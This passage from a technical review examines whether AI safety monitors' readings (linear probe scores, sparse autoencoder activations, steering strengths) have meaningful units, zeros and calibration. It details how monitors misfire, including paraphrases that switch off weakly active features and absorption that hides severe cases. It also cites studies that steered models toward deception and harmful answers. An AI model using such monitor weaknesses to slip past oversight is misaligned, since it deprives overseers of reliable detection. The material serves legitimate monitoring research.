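| Average | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

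The raw scores are poor measures of log-odds. Lack of data is a likely cause, because each probe had 800 training examples and between 2,304 and 4,096 weights. Mishra and colleagues used regularisation, but evidently not enough to prevent overconfidence. For a statistics question about p-values, one probe gave the wrong answer a 100.0% probability of being correct and the right answer 0.3%. Platt scaling made these probabilities less extreme, at 79.5% and 24.9%, but the wrong answer still scored higher.

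The sample is too small for Platt scaling's lower error to support the interval claim. Mishra and colleagues had only about 100 cases for fitting each map, and they suspect that isotonic regression overfitted. Each ECE comes from about 100 test cases. If these were spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance. Much of the 0.135 that remains after Platt scaling could therefore be noise, but the raw average of 0.341 is too large to explain this way.

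Other probes have been better calibrated. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports ECEs of 0.010 or less for probes that detect machine-written text. Low error is easier to achieve when most cases are clear-cut, because probabilities near 0 and 1 are then correct. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.072 for a linear probe after Platt scaling. The average squared error of the probe's probabilities fell only from 0.198 to 0.184, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The probe was better calibrated after scaling but still gave limited information about individual cases.

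### A probe that underestimated the stakes

The probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* looks for conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each test conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers removed conversations rated 4 to 7 as ambiguous, then balanced the test sets so that half the conversations were high-stakes. On most of the six datasets, the probe's probabilities were too low compared with the ratings. In a summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues say that such underestimates may be acceptable for filtering but would need correction before the probe is used for decisions that affect users.

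This result is hard to interpret as a calibration error because the researchers compared the probabilities with the "observed mean stakes rating". If this is an average of the 1-to-10 ratings, they compared how likely a conversation is to be high-stakes with how high its stakes are. For example, a probability of 100% would be correct for a conversation rated 8 out of 10 if that conversation is certainly high-stakes.

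The error could also reverse direction in live traffic. Suppose the probe gives a group of conversations a 60% probability of being high-stakes, and 75% of them are high-stakes in a balanced test. If only 1 conversation in 100 is high-stakes in practice, the odds for this group fall from 3:1 to about 3:99, a probability of about 3%. The 60% score, an underestimate in the test, would then be a large overestimate.

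McKenzie and colleagues avoided part of the problem by relying on the order of the probe's scores. To choose uncertain cases for a classifier that uses more compute, they took those nearest the median score instead of those nearest 50%.

### What a map of the score cannot recover

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, separate the errors that recalibration can fix from those it can't. They divide the average squared error of a recalibrated score into three parts:

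error = outcome noise + information hidden by the score + mapping error

Outcome noise is the error that would remain even if the prediction used all the available inputs. Mapping error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the true frequency at each score. Changing how scores are mapped to probabilities can reduce only the mapping error.

In their example, a model states 90% confidence in every answer, but 20% of its answers are wrong because it confuses minutes with hours. Changing the stated confidence to 80% makes it perfectly calibrated but only reduces the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining error comes from information that the stated confidence leaves out, since anyone who checked the units could identify every wrong answer. A misuse probe's score could leave out information in the same way if all its false alarms came from nurses asking about drug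 doses.

Dey and colleagues then tested recalibration after the difficulty, task or subject of the questions changed. They started with a score based on the probability a model gave its own answer, and trained a separate probe to predict correctness from richer inputs. Refitting the map on 500 unlabelled new questions, with the probe's predictions in place of labels, reduced squared error by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with isotonic regression on the old questions. But using the probe's predictions directly gave a lower error in all six settings. In a different test with yes-or-no questions, a predictor that used a model's hidden states also beat the best order-preserving map fitted to that model's predictions, for all four models.

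Lower error did not always lead to better decisions. On a set of mathematics problems with an acceptance threshold of 0.9, refitting the map lowered one model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero.

### Saturated readings

Even if a score has equal steps, rounding can hide them once the sigmoid has converted the score to a probability. The sigmoid turns scores of 4, 7 and 10 into 0.982, 0.9991 and 0.99995. A log with two decimal places would show 0.98, 1.00 and 1.00, although going from 7 to 10 multiplies the odds by 20. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the sigmoid of any score above about 6.2 rounds to exactly 1. If harm occurs in 1 request in 10,000, a request reaches even odds of being harmful at a score of about 9.2, so all the scores near that point would look identical. Storing the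 score from before the sigmoid avoids this.

In the medical study, some probes gave nearly all cases in a register probabilities close to 0 or 1. The most accurate cutoff was then sometimes so extreme that its published value rounds to 0.00 or 1.00.

Saturation can also happen before the probe reads the activations. Many language models have normalisation layers, which rescale an activation vector before the next computation. A common type divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so for a vector with n entries, the result has length √n before any learned rescaling. A probe with weights w and constant b that reads this result cannot score above |w|√n + b, where |w| is the length of w.

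Suppose a concept has strength a along one direction, and the rest of the activation vector is perpendicular to it with length 10. After normalisation, the component along that direction is a/√(a² + 100) of its maximum possible value. Strengths of 5, 10, 20 and 40 give 0.45, 0.71, 0.89 and 0.97, so each doubling adds less than the one before. The high-stakes probe uses activations from before normalisation, so this maximum does not apply to it.

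The AUC also saturates. The table compares it with the share of harmful requests that a monitor misses when it flags 1 in 10,000 harmless requests, assuming the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow normal distributions with equal spread. Separation is the distance between the two means in standard deviations.

| Separation | AUC | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.983 | 76% |
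| 4 | 0.998 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 1% |

When the separation increases from 4 to 6, the AUC rises by only 0.002, while the miss rate falls from 39% to 1%. Equal steps in AUC therefore do not mean equal improvements in a monitor, and a developer who rounds the AUC to two decimal places could not use it to tell these two probes apart.

### An interval scale of evidence for one population

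If a probe passes a calibration test, possibly after Platt scaling, equal steps in its score mean equal steps in log-odds for the population it was tested on. This may not hold for every group within that population. Suppose half the requests with a certain score are in English, and 95% of the English requests are harmful but only 65% of the others are. A stated probability of 80% would be correct overall, but too low for the English requests and too high for the others. It would also become wrong overall if the share of English requests changed.

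The test may also have too little data at the scores that matter most. At a log-likelihood ratio of 9.2, harmful requests are 10,000 times as likely as harmless ones to produce the score. If 10% of harmful requests score around that level, only 1 harmless request in 100,000 does. A test with a few thousand requests would probably include no harmless ones at that level, so the developer would be assuming that the straight line continues beyond the data.

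Even a perfectly calibrated hostility score measures how likely a text is to be hostile, not how hostile it is. The score would be 4.6 for the earlier mild insult, which is 99% likely to be hostile, and −0.8 for the possible death threat, which is 30% likely to be. Improving a probe's calibration would bring its scores closer to these values, so the insult would still score far above the possible threat.

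## Whether sparse features have a real zero and a fixed unit

A calibrated probe score of 0 means even odds that a text has a property, not that the property is absent. Sparse feature activations look more like a ratio scale because they are never negative and are 0 on most tokens. An operator might therefore read 0 as "no hostility" and 8 as twice as much hostility as 4.

The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation, so an activation of 8 adds a vector twice as long as an activation of 4 does, and an activation of 0 adds nothing. The activation therefore measures the feature's contribution to the reconstruction on a ratio scale, but it does not necessarily measure hostility on one.

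### Rescaling a feature

Write f for a feature's activation and d for its decoder direction. For any positive number c,

f·d = (c·f)·(d/c)

Suppose a feature's direction has length 2 and its activation is 3, so the feature adds a vector of length 6 to the reconstruction. If a developer doubles the feature's encoder weights and bias and halves its direction (c = 2), the activation becomes 6 and the direction's length becomes 1, but the feature still adds a vector of length 6. A monitor with a threshold of 5 would then raise an alarm that it didn't raise before, although the language model and the reconstruction are the same.

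Many autoencoders train with a penalty on the size of the activations, so developers need a convention for the length of the directions. Without one, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction. The usual convention is a length of 1. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) describes restoring this length after every training step. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes correcting the lengths once, after training, by dividing each direction by its length and multiplying the feature's encoder weights and bias by that length. Other developers leave the lengths free and penalise the activation times the length of the direction, which rescaling does not change. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use this product as the activation itself.

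Once every direction has length 1, the unit depends on the scale of the language model's activation vectors, which developers often change when training autoencoders. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind, divided these vectors by a constant C so that their average squared length was 1, then converted the finished autoencoders back to the original scale. If C were 100, an activation of 0.06 during training would be 6 in the published version.

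An arbitrary unit doesn't rule out a ratio scale, since for any single feature an 8 is still twice a 4 whatever the value of c. Comparisons between features are less reliable. If both directions have length 1, activations of 7.5 for "insult" and 2.5 for "threat" mean that the insult feature adds a vector three times as long, but not that the text is three times as insulting as it is threatening. Comparisons between autoencoders have the same weakness, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that a coefficient of 1 doesn't necessarily change the model's activations equally in two different autoencoders.

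*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that two autoencoders can both reconstruct their inputs perfectly, and a feature in one can have the same direction as a feature in the other, yet the two features' activations can have zero similarity. An operator who replaces an autoencoder therefore can't reuse the old threshold on a new feature just because its direction matches the old one.

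### Where zero falls

For each feature, the encoder applies ReLU to w·x + b, where x is the model's activation vector, w is the feature's encoder weights and b is its bias. Suppose w·x is 2, 5 and 9 for three messages. With a bias of −1, the feature's activations are 1, 4 and 8, so the third is twice the second. With a bias of −3, they are 0, 2 and 6, so the third is three times the second and the first message appears to contain none of the concept. Training sets the bias to help reconstruct activation vectors from few active features, which does not require zero to fall at the point where the concept begins.

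Some autoencoders add a second constant. In the JumpReLU design, which Gemma Scope uses, each feature has a learned cut-off θ:

f = z if z > θ, and otherwise 0

With a cut-off of 3, a score of 2.9 gives an activation of 0 and a score of 3.1 gives an activation of 3.1, so the activation is never between 0 and 3. A zero resembles a laboratory report of "not detected", which covers every amount too small for the test to find.

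TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest scores on each token, so the score a feature needs to be active depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose k is 2 and a hostility feature has a score of 3. If the other features score 2.5 and 1, its activation is 3. If the message also discusses football and train times, and the features for those topics score 6 and 5, the hostility feature's activation is 0, even though its score is still 3.

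### Shrinkage under an L1 penalty

The penalty on the size of activations, called an L1 penalty, also distorts the readings directly. Suppose an activation vector contains a single concept with strength g, and the matching feature has a direction of length 1. Training chooses the activation f to minimise

(g − f)² + λf

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The slope of this sum is zero when −2(g − f) + λ = 0, which gives

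f = g − λ/2

If g is less than λ/2, the best activation is 0. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a concept with strength 1 gets an activation of 1/2 when λ is 1.

With λ = 2, strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 become activations of 0, 1, 3 and 7. The positive activations preserve the differences between strengths but not their ratios. For example, a strength of 4 is twice a strength of 2, but its activation is three times as large. In this simple case, the penalty turns a ratio scale into an interval scale with a floor at zero, and the weakest instance of the concept no longer registers. Real features overlap, and the encoder applies the same formula to all inputs, so the amount subtracted is not exactly constant.

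The size of the effect varies. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a toy network that represents 32 synthetic concepts in 8 dimensions. Bal then kept the same features active and adjusted only their activations to reconstruct the vectors as well as possible. On average, the activations rose by 22.5% in an autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty but fell by only 0.05% in a TopK autoencoder, which has no such penalty. For models of board games, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports reconstructions at about 98% of their proper size for chess and about 80% for Othello.

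Rajamanoharan and colleagues reduced shrinkage with a gated autoencoder, in which one part of the encoder selects the active features and another estimates how large their activations should be. The penalty applies only to the first part. The average size of the reconstructions was about right. When the researchers instead corrected only the sizes of an ordinary autoencoder's activations, they got a small part of the improvement, so the penalty had evidently also affected the directions that the autoencoder learned. An unbiased average size doesn't show that zero is in the right place.

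### Absorption by a more specific feature

A feature can be inactive even when its concept is present, because another feature represents the concept instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied features for the first letters of words in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. One feature was active on most tokens that begin with S but not on the word "short". A linear probe could still detect the S, and the model could spell the word.

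A separate feature for "short" was active instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe's "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

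Training favours this arrangement, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions p and q, each of length 1, and the activation vector for the word "short" is p + q. Two separate features would need activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature with direction (p + q)/√2 can produce the same vector with an activation of about 1.41. The single feature therefore gives fewer active features and a smaller L1 penalty, provided that the "starts with S" feature is trained to stay off for this word.

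Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss when one concept always implies another, and found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the number of features or how many could be active did not eliminate it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, adds ways to detect partial absorption and absorption by several specific features together.

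Absorption could make an alarm rank severe cases below mild ones. If an autoencoder has one feature for threats and another for bomb threats, the general feature might be active on "you'll regret this" but be 0 on a detailed bomb threat. Absorption might also explain why some passages highly relevant to brain science did not activate Anthropic's brain science feature. A classifier trained on many features can avoid the problem by giving weight to the specific ones too.

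A feature can also miss a concept that is the opposite of the one it detects. In Bal's toy network, some pairs of concepts pointed in opposite directions along the same line, and the autoencoder learned one feature for each line. Activations can't be negative, so each feature responded to only one of the two concepts. Bal's better TopK autoencoder had a closely matching direction for all 22 concepts that the network represented well, but for two of them the matching feature was never active in 500 examples. If a language model represented calm and hostility as opposites, a single feature for calm would read 0 on every hostile message. There is little evidence from real models. When Bal tested 83 concepts on an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, only seven had a matching direction, and one of those never activated its feature.

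### Paraphrases and the TopK cut-off

If an activation measures a concept, it should persist when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 small in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They had GPT-4o write two paraphrases of each of 150 texts, checked by hand that the meaning was the same, and kept 295 pairs. They measured sensitivity, the probability that a feature active on the original is still active on the paraphrase.

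They trained autoencoders with 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 features and k set to 32, 64 or 128, with three training runs for each of the nine combinations. The main results are for rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors.

| Features kept (k) | Sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 |
| 64 | 0.591 |
| 128 | 0.497 |

At k = 128, a rare feature that was active on a text had only an even chance of being active on its paraphrase, a sensitivity of about 0.5. Average sensitivity stayed between 0.570 and 0.589 as the total number of features changed. Common features, those active at least half the time, were much more stable. Their sensitivity fell only from 0.998 in the smallest autoencoder with k = 32 to 0.956 in the largest with k = 128.

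Features vanish more often at larger k, even though more of them can be active, because a larger k admits weaker features whose scores are closer together. The gap between the lowest score admitted and the highest one rejected was below 0.01 for 10% of texts at k = 32, 27% at k = 64 and 54% at k = 128. When the gap is that narrow, a small change in wording can reorder the features around the cut-off. From k = 32 to k = 128, the largest autoencoder's reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89, so a developer who chose k by reconstruction error alone would pick the setting with the least stable rare features.

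Huang and colleagues also sorted the selected features into eight equal groups by how far their scores exceeded the cut-off on the original text. These figures are for k = 128 and cover both common and rare features.

| Distance above the cut-off | Features that lost their place |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.16 | 94.1% |
| 0.16 to 0.34 | 89.6% |
| 0.34 to 0.56 | 83.0% |
| 0.56 to 0.88 | 67.7% |
| 0.88 to 1.31 | 44.7% |
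| 1.31 to 2.1 | 20.3% |
| 2.1 to 4.47 | 8.0% |
| More than 4.47 | 0.6% |

Strong activations therefore survive rewording far better than weak ones. An alarm that requires a high activation is safer in one respect, since a paraphrase is unlikely to remove a feature far above the cut-off. A zero is much less informative, because it could mean either that the concept is absent or that its score fell just below the cut-off.

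The highest rates in the table probably overstate how often a positive activation disappears. The table covers 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs, so it seems to include every selected feature. At large k, the last few selected scores are often negative, and ReLU had already set those activations to 0. When the paraphrase pushed these features out of the top k, no positive activation was lost. Zeros in these autoencoders therefore come from ReLU as well as from competition.

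Huang and colleagues also averaged the activation vectors over each text before encoding them, while a live monitor usually reads one token at a time. Some features may respond to particular words, and these should switch off when the words change. Low sensitivity was less of a problem in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where rare features had a sensitivity of 0.987 at k = 32 and 0.929 in a larger autoencoder with k = 128.

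The researchers also tried to fix the problem by adding a training penalty that applies when a feature active on the original text risks losing its place to a close competitor on the paraphrase. On 1,712 new pairs, the penalty raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely changed the reconstruction error. It helped slightly in Qwen and not at all in Gemma 2 9B.

Learned cut-offs have a similar weakness. In a public JumpReLU autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, paraphrasing the text switched off 61.8% of the active features whose scores had been closest to the cut-off, compared with 1.5% of those farthest above it. Competition for a fixed number of places can't explain this, because each JumpReLU feature has its own cut-off.

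### Identical outputs from different coordinates

Giving every direction a length of 1 fixes the unit only if lengths in the language model's activation space mean something. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved a theorem about the final layer that gives reason to doubt this. Write h(x) for a model's final-layer vector on input x, and W for the table of weights that converts it into a score for each possible next token. Suppose a second model has final-layer vectors h*(x) with the same number of entries, a table W*, and the same output scores:

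W*h*(x) = W h(x) for every input x

Then there is one invertible matrix M, the same for all inputs, such that

h*(x) = M h(x)

The theorem assumes that the vectors h(x) span the whole space and that neither table maps a nonzero vector to zero. The second assumption means that some matrix L undoes W*. The main step of the proof is to multiply both sides of the first equation by L, which gives h*(x) = LW h(x), so M is LW. If the output step also adds constants, the two models' vectors can differ by a fixed shift t, so that h*(x) = M h(x) + t. This is called an affine change of coordinates.

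Conversely, anyone can apply such a change to a model's final layer and adjust the output weights and constants to cancel it. Suppose the final-layer vector is (3, 1) and the weights for one token are (1, 2), which gives a score of 3 + 2 = 5. Doubling the first entry and halving its weight gives (6, 1) and (0.5, 2), and the score is still 5. But the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3), which had the same length, become (6, 1) and (2, 3), with lengths of about 6.1 and 3.6.

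Suppose an autoencoder has one feature along each axis, with directions of length 1. On the vector (3, 1), the two activations are 3 and 1. In the new coordinates they are 6 and 1, so a threshold of 5 on the first feature now raises an alarm, although the model produces the same text. Shifting the coordinates would also move the zero point. The model's behaviour therefore doesn't determine the lengths or the zero point in its final layer.

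A probe's score survives if the developer transforms the probe along with the coordinates. With weights (2, −1), the vector (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 = 5. Halving the probe's first weight gives (1, −1), which scores 6 − 1 = 5 on the new vector (6, 1). In general, the new probe undoes the change and then applies the old one:

s*(h*) = s(M⁻¹(h* − t)) = s(h)

The old weights would give 12 − 1 = 11 on the new vector, so the probe has to change too. A developer can likewise transform an autoencoder's encoder and decoder without changing any activation. The autoencoder's directions may then no longer have length 1, and rescaling them to length 1 would change the activations.

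The training loss for a logistic regression probe depends only on its scores, so with enough data and no penalty on large weights, retraining gives the same scores in either set of coordinates. Retraining an autoencoder can give different scores, because it is trained to reduce squared errors in the activation vector, which depend on the vector's scale. If one direction is 100 times as large as another, the same percentage error along it counts 10,000 times as much.

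Stretching some dimensions more than others can change which features the autoencoder learns. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, generated data from 16 known directions in an eight-dimensional space, then stretched some dimensions up to 100 times as much as others. Autoencoders trained in the original coordinates learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to the true ones. When the coordinates were fully mismatched, the similarity fell to about 0.5, even though the data contained the same information.

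Lee and Kondor's theorem covers only the final layer, while many monitors read earlier ones. An operator can also still use one unchanged model consistently, just as a builder can measure a house with any stick that keeps its length. Lee and Kondor reply that choosing one model to work with does not make its coordinates part of the information it represents.

### A unit taken from ordinary activity

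Wilam tries to turn readings from inside a model into proper measurements by defining the unit from data. The method, called a calibrated concept profile, reads individual neurons (single entries of a vector computed inside each layer) rather than sparse features. For each concept, it uses the controlled prompt sets described earlier, with surrounding factors drawn at declared rates.

To study "for" loops in Python, Wilam generated 720 prompts that contain a loop (set A) and 720 that contain the word "for" in another role, such as in a comment (set B). A third set, C, contains ordinary code. If a neuron's activation is x, its standardised activation is

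z = (x − μ₀)/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over set C at the same kind of position in a prompt. The profile has one entry per neuron, the mean of z over set A minus the mean over set B. Suppose a neuron ordinarily averages 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its mean is 4.5 for loops and 3.5 for the word alone. The standardised means are 3 and 1, so its entry is 2. It responds to the loop by two of its ordinary spreads more than to the word.

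This gives the numbers a stated unit and zero. An entry of 0 means that the loop produces the same average response as the word does in other roles. Drawing sets A and B a second time provides a noise level, calculated from the cosine similarity between the two profiles:

noise unit = √(2(1 − cosine))

Wilam then ran nine checks on OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model trained to write code. Some checks needed data available for only 31 of the 188 Python constructs, and one applied to only eight.

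| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Do two draws of prompts agree? | Median cosine of 0.986 |
| How many prompts does a stable profile need? | A median of 56 out of 720 |
| Does prompt length matter? | Yes, for eight kinds of statement |
| Does the mix of surrounding factors matter? | Yes, by a median of 2.34 noise units |
| Are the stated error ranges wide enough? | Too narrow for 33 constructs |
| Do sets A and B contain the same neighbouring constructs? | No, for all eight tested |
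| Does a profile remain after shuffling the A and B labels? | No, all 31 passed |
| Do two halves of one set produce a false profile? | No, all 31 passed |
| Does the minimum allowed value of σ₀ matter? | Hardly |

Only the shuffled-label and split-half checks have a pass mark. The other checks limit how researchers may use the readings. For example, the fourth result means that profiles from different mixes of code are not comparable, even though both concern the same construct.

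The neurons with the largest entries also affect what the model does. For 16 constructs, Wilam set the top 5% of neurons to zero and measured the model's error where the grammar determines the next token. At the end of the main training run, this raised the error by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing random neurons did, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct token by about 0.67. The effect was larger than the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs.

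The unit, the neurons' ordinary spread, is explicit but not fixed, because it shrank during training. As a result, the standardised size of the response grew for 144 of 169 constructs, even though the raw size fell for 148. Wilam therefore compares response sizes using raw activations. When Wilam defined "the same kind of position" more loosely, the set of neurons in the top 5% also changed, and its median overlap with the original set was 73% to 87%.

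The method would also need more work before it could support a safety alarm. Wilam built it for Python constructs, which a parser can identify with certainty, but no equivalent parser exists for threats or deception. He has not yet repeated it on a second model. A loop is either present or absent, so the results don't show whether a larger entry in the profile means more of a concept. The profile also averages over hundreds of prompts, whereas a monitor must judge one request at a time.

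Measuring sparse features in standard deviations would also make the same activation look more extreme for a rarer feature. Suppose two features always have an activation of 5 when they are active, but one is active on 1 token in 100 and the other on 1 in 1,000. Their standard deviations are about 0.50 and 0.16, so an activation of 5 is about 10 standard deviations above the mean for the first feature and 32 for the second. An alarm set at several standard deviations above the mean would therefore treat the second activation as more extreme only because that feature is rarer.

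## What steering experiments show about activation strength

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it runs, which lets researchers test whether the direction affects what the model does. It also suggests an argument about measurement. If adding more of a "hostility" direction makes a model's replies more hostile, then the amount of that direction in an ordinary activation vector seems to measure how intense the hostility is. The argument has four premises:

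1. Adding more of the direction produces more of the behaviour.
2. The amount of behaviour shows how intense the concept is inside the model.
3. The direction that changes the behaviour is the one the monitor reads.
4. Activation that a researcher adds works like activation that arises from ordinary text.

Experiments support the link between dose and behaviour over a limited range. They give less support to the other premises.

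### A dose-response experiment

A steering experiment resembles a drug trial, in which researchers give several doses and record the response to each. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered the open model Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and a user asks about it. They instructed the model to report truthfully in one version and to deflect in another. They then trained a logistic regression probe to separate the activations of honest and dishonest replies, and used its weights as the steering direction.

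Write d for that direction, scaled to length 1, and Δ for the gap between the average honest and average dishonest activations along it. The simplest of their methods replaces each activation vector h with

h′ = h + α·Δ·d

A strength α of 1 therefore shifts the model's activations by the distance between the two averages. The model then answers new scenarios under the deceptive instructions at several strengths, and a second language model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for honesty and for coherence. At the best settings, the study's three steering methods scored about 62 to 77 for honesty and about 87 to 89 for coherence.

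A judge of this kind has trouble with damaged text, because gibberish is neither honest nor dishonest. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, avoid this by calculating the probabilities of two fixed answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review:

preference = log [P(favourable) / P(unfavourable)]

Suppose the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.005 before steering, and 0.0002 and 0.00001 after it. The preference rises from 1.4 to 3.0, even though the model has become about 100 times less likely to write either review. Xu and colleagues therefore track the combined probability of the two answers separately, as a measure they call utility.

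### From a near-linear range to incoherence

In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models, Xu and colleagues found that preference typically rises almost linearly at small steering strengths, then bends and levels off. Utility is highest near a strength of 0 and falls as steering gets stronger in either direction. They fitted these curves with a formula based on the assumption that strong steering pushes activations out of the region that later layers can process. The formula accounted for more than 95% of the variation in most settings, but it has up to nine adjustable constants, so the close fit is only weak evidence for that explanation.

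At high steering strengths, a judge's score for the target behaviour often falls instead of levelling off. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. The score usually peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 across all trials, compared with about 88 when they prompted the model to show the behaviour instead. A judge may find no trait in incoherent text, so the decline doesn't show that the model represents the trait less strongly at high strengths.

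The usable range of steering strengths can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered a model towards harmful answers on 313 prompts. At strength 1, all 313 replies were coherent, but only one was harmful. At strength 3, 63 were coherent, and at strength 5, four were. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that coherence in Qwen 2.5 7B collapses sooner and more steeply when steering amplifies a trait than when it suppresses one, so a strength that preserves coherence when suppressing a trait may not preserve it when amplifying one.

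Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the shape of such curves for a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. Let p(z) be the probability that the next word is z, and let M(z) be the average log-probability of z in texts with the concept minus its average in texts without it. Steering along the difference between the two groups' average activations gives

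p(z at strength α) = p(z)·e^(α·M(z)) / total

where the total is the sum of p(z)·e^(α·M(z)) over all words, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model answering "How are you?" can choose only "fine", "happy" or "ecstatic", with M equal to 0, 1 and 2 for a "joy" direction.

| Strength | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
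| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% |

As steering strength increases, "happy" and "ecstatic" together rise from 10% to nearly 100% in an S-shaped curve. "Happy" alone peaks at about 32%, near a strength of 2.25, then falls as "ecstatic" replaces it. A researcher who counted only "happy" would wrongly conclude that steering beyond that strength makes the model's output less joyful.

In tests on eleven language models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the share of replies containing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as steering strength increased, although at some strengths the models produced mostly punctuation. They also proved that at extreme strengths, the output of a model with normalisation layers stops depending on the prompt, because the added vector outweighs everything else once those layers rescale the total. A plateau in a steering curve can therefore result from this rescaling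 rather than from the concept reaching its maximum intensity.

### Inputs that respond in the opposite direction

A curve averaged over many prompts can rise even when the model responds the wrong way to many of them. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat with two-choice questions in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). They steered the model by adding the average difference between its activations for answers that show the behaviour and for answers that don't, then measured how far its preference between the two answers moved. The preference moved in the wrong direction for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

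*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already named this pattern anti-steerability and traced part of it to incidental properties of the data. Excessive steering strength is an unlikely explanation for the later results, because Braun and colleagues mostly used a strength of 1, which adds only the average difference between the two kinds of answer. If steering shifts two thirds of inputs by +3 and the rest by −2, the average shift is still +1.3, even though adding the direction reduces the behaviour for a third of the inputs.

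Results conflict on whether developers can predict these failures. Braun and colleagues found that steering is more reliable when the two groups of activations are far apart relative to their spread. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between steering success and the gap between the groups. They did not divide the gap by the spread, so two groups could count as far apart even if they overlapped heavily.

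### Anthropic's 2024 study of feature steering

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early quantitative test of whether a sparse feature's label predicts its effect. Researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20. The model kept most of its accuracy on general knowledge questions at strengths between −5 and 5, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

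Within the range, some features did what their labels suggested. Raising a "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But raising a "gender bias awareness" feature, which activates on discussions of gender bias, increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. The anti-abortion feature also shifted answers about immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for an immigration feature. Anthropic had labelled the features by the texts that activate them, and concluded that a feature's effect may not match those texts. An alarm on the gender bias feature could therefore detect discussions of bias well and still be a poor measure of how biased the model's answers will be.

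The 29 features all had the same usable range, which surprised the researchers. Later work found more variation. In the study by Bas and Novak, the best strength depended on the behaviour, and a few formatting habits kept improving at strengths that ruined other behaviours. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each sparse feature they had to add to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, 23 features needed a strength of 2, 39 needed 3, 25 needed 5 and one needed 10, while 12 never reached the target.

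Features whose directions lay close to many others tended to need less steering strength. Khan and colleagues suggest that adding such a feature also adds some of its neighbours, which push the model the same way. If so, the size of the effect partly reflects how many nearby features the autoencoder has. Their refusal detector found only 57.5% of refusals, so the reported strengths are probably overestimates, but this is unlikely to explain all of the variation between features.

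### Potency and efficacy

Comparing steering between two settings requires a distinction familiar from pharmacology. Potency concerns how much of a drug produces a given effect, and efficacy concerns how large the effect can become. A simple dose-response curve has a separate number for each:

effect = E_max × dose / (dose + EC50)

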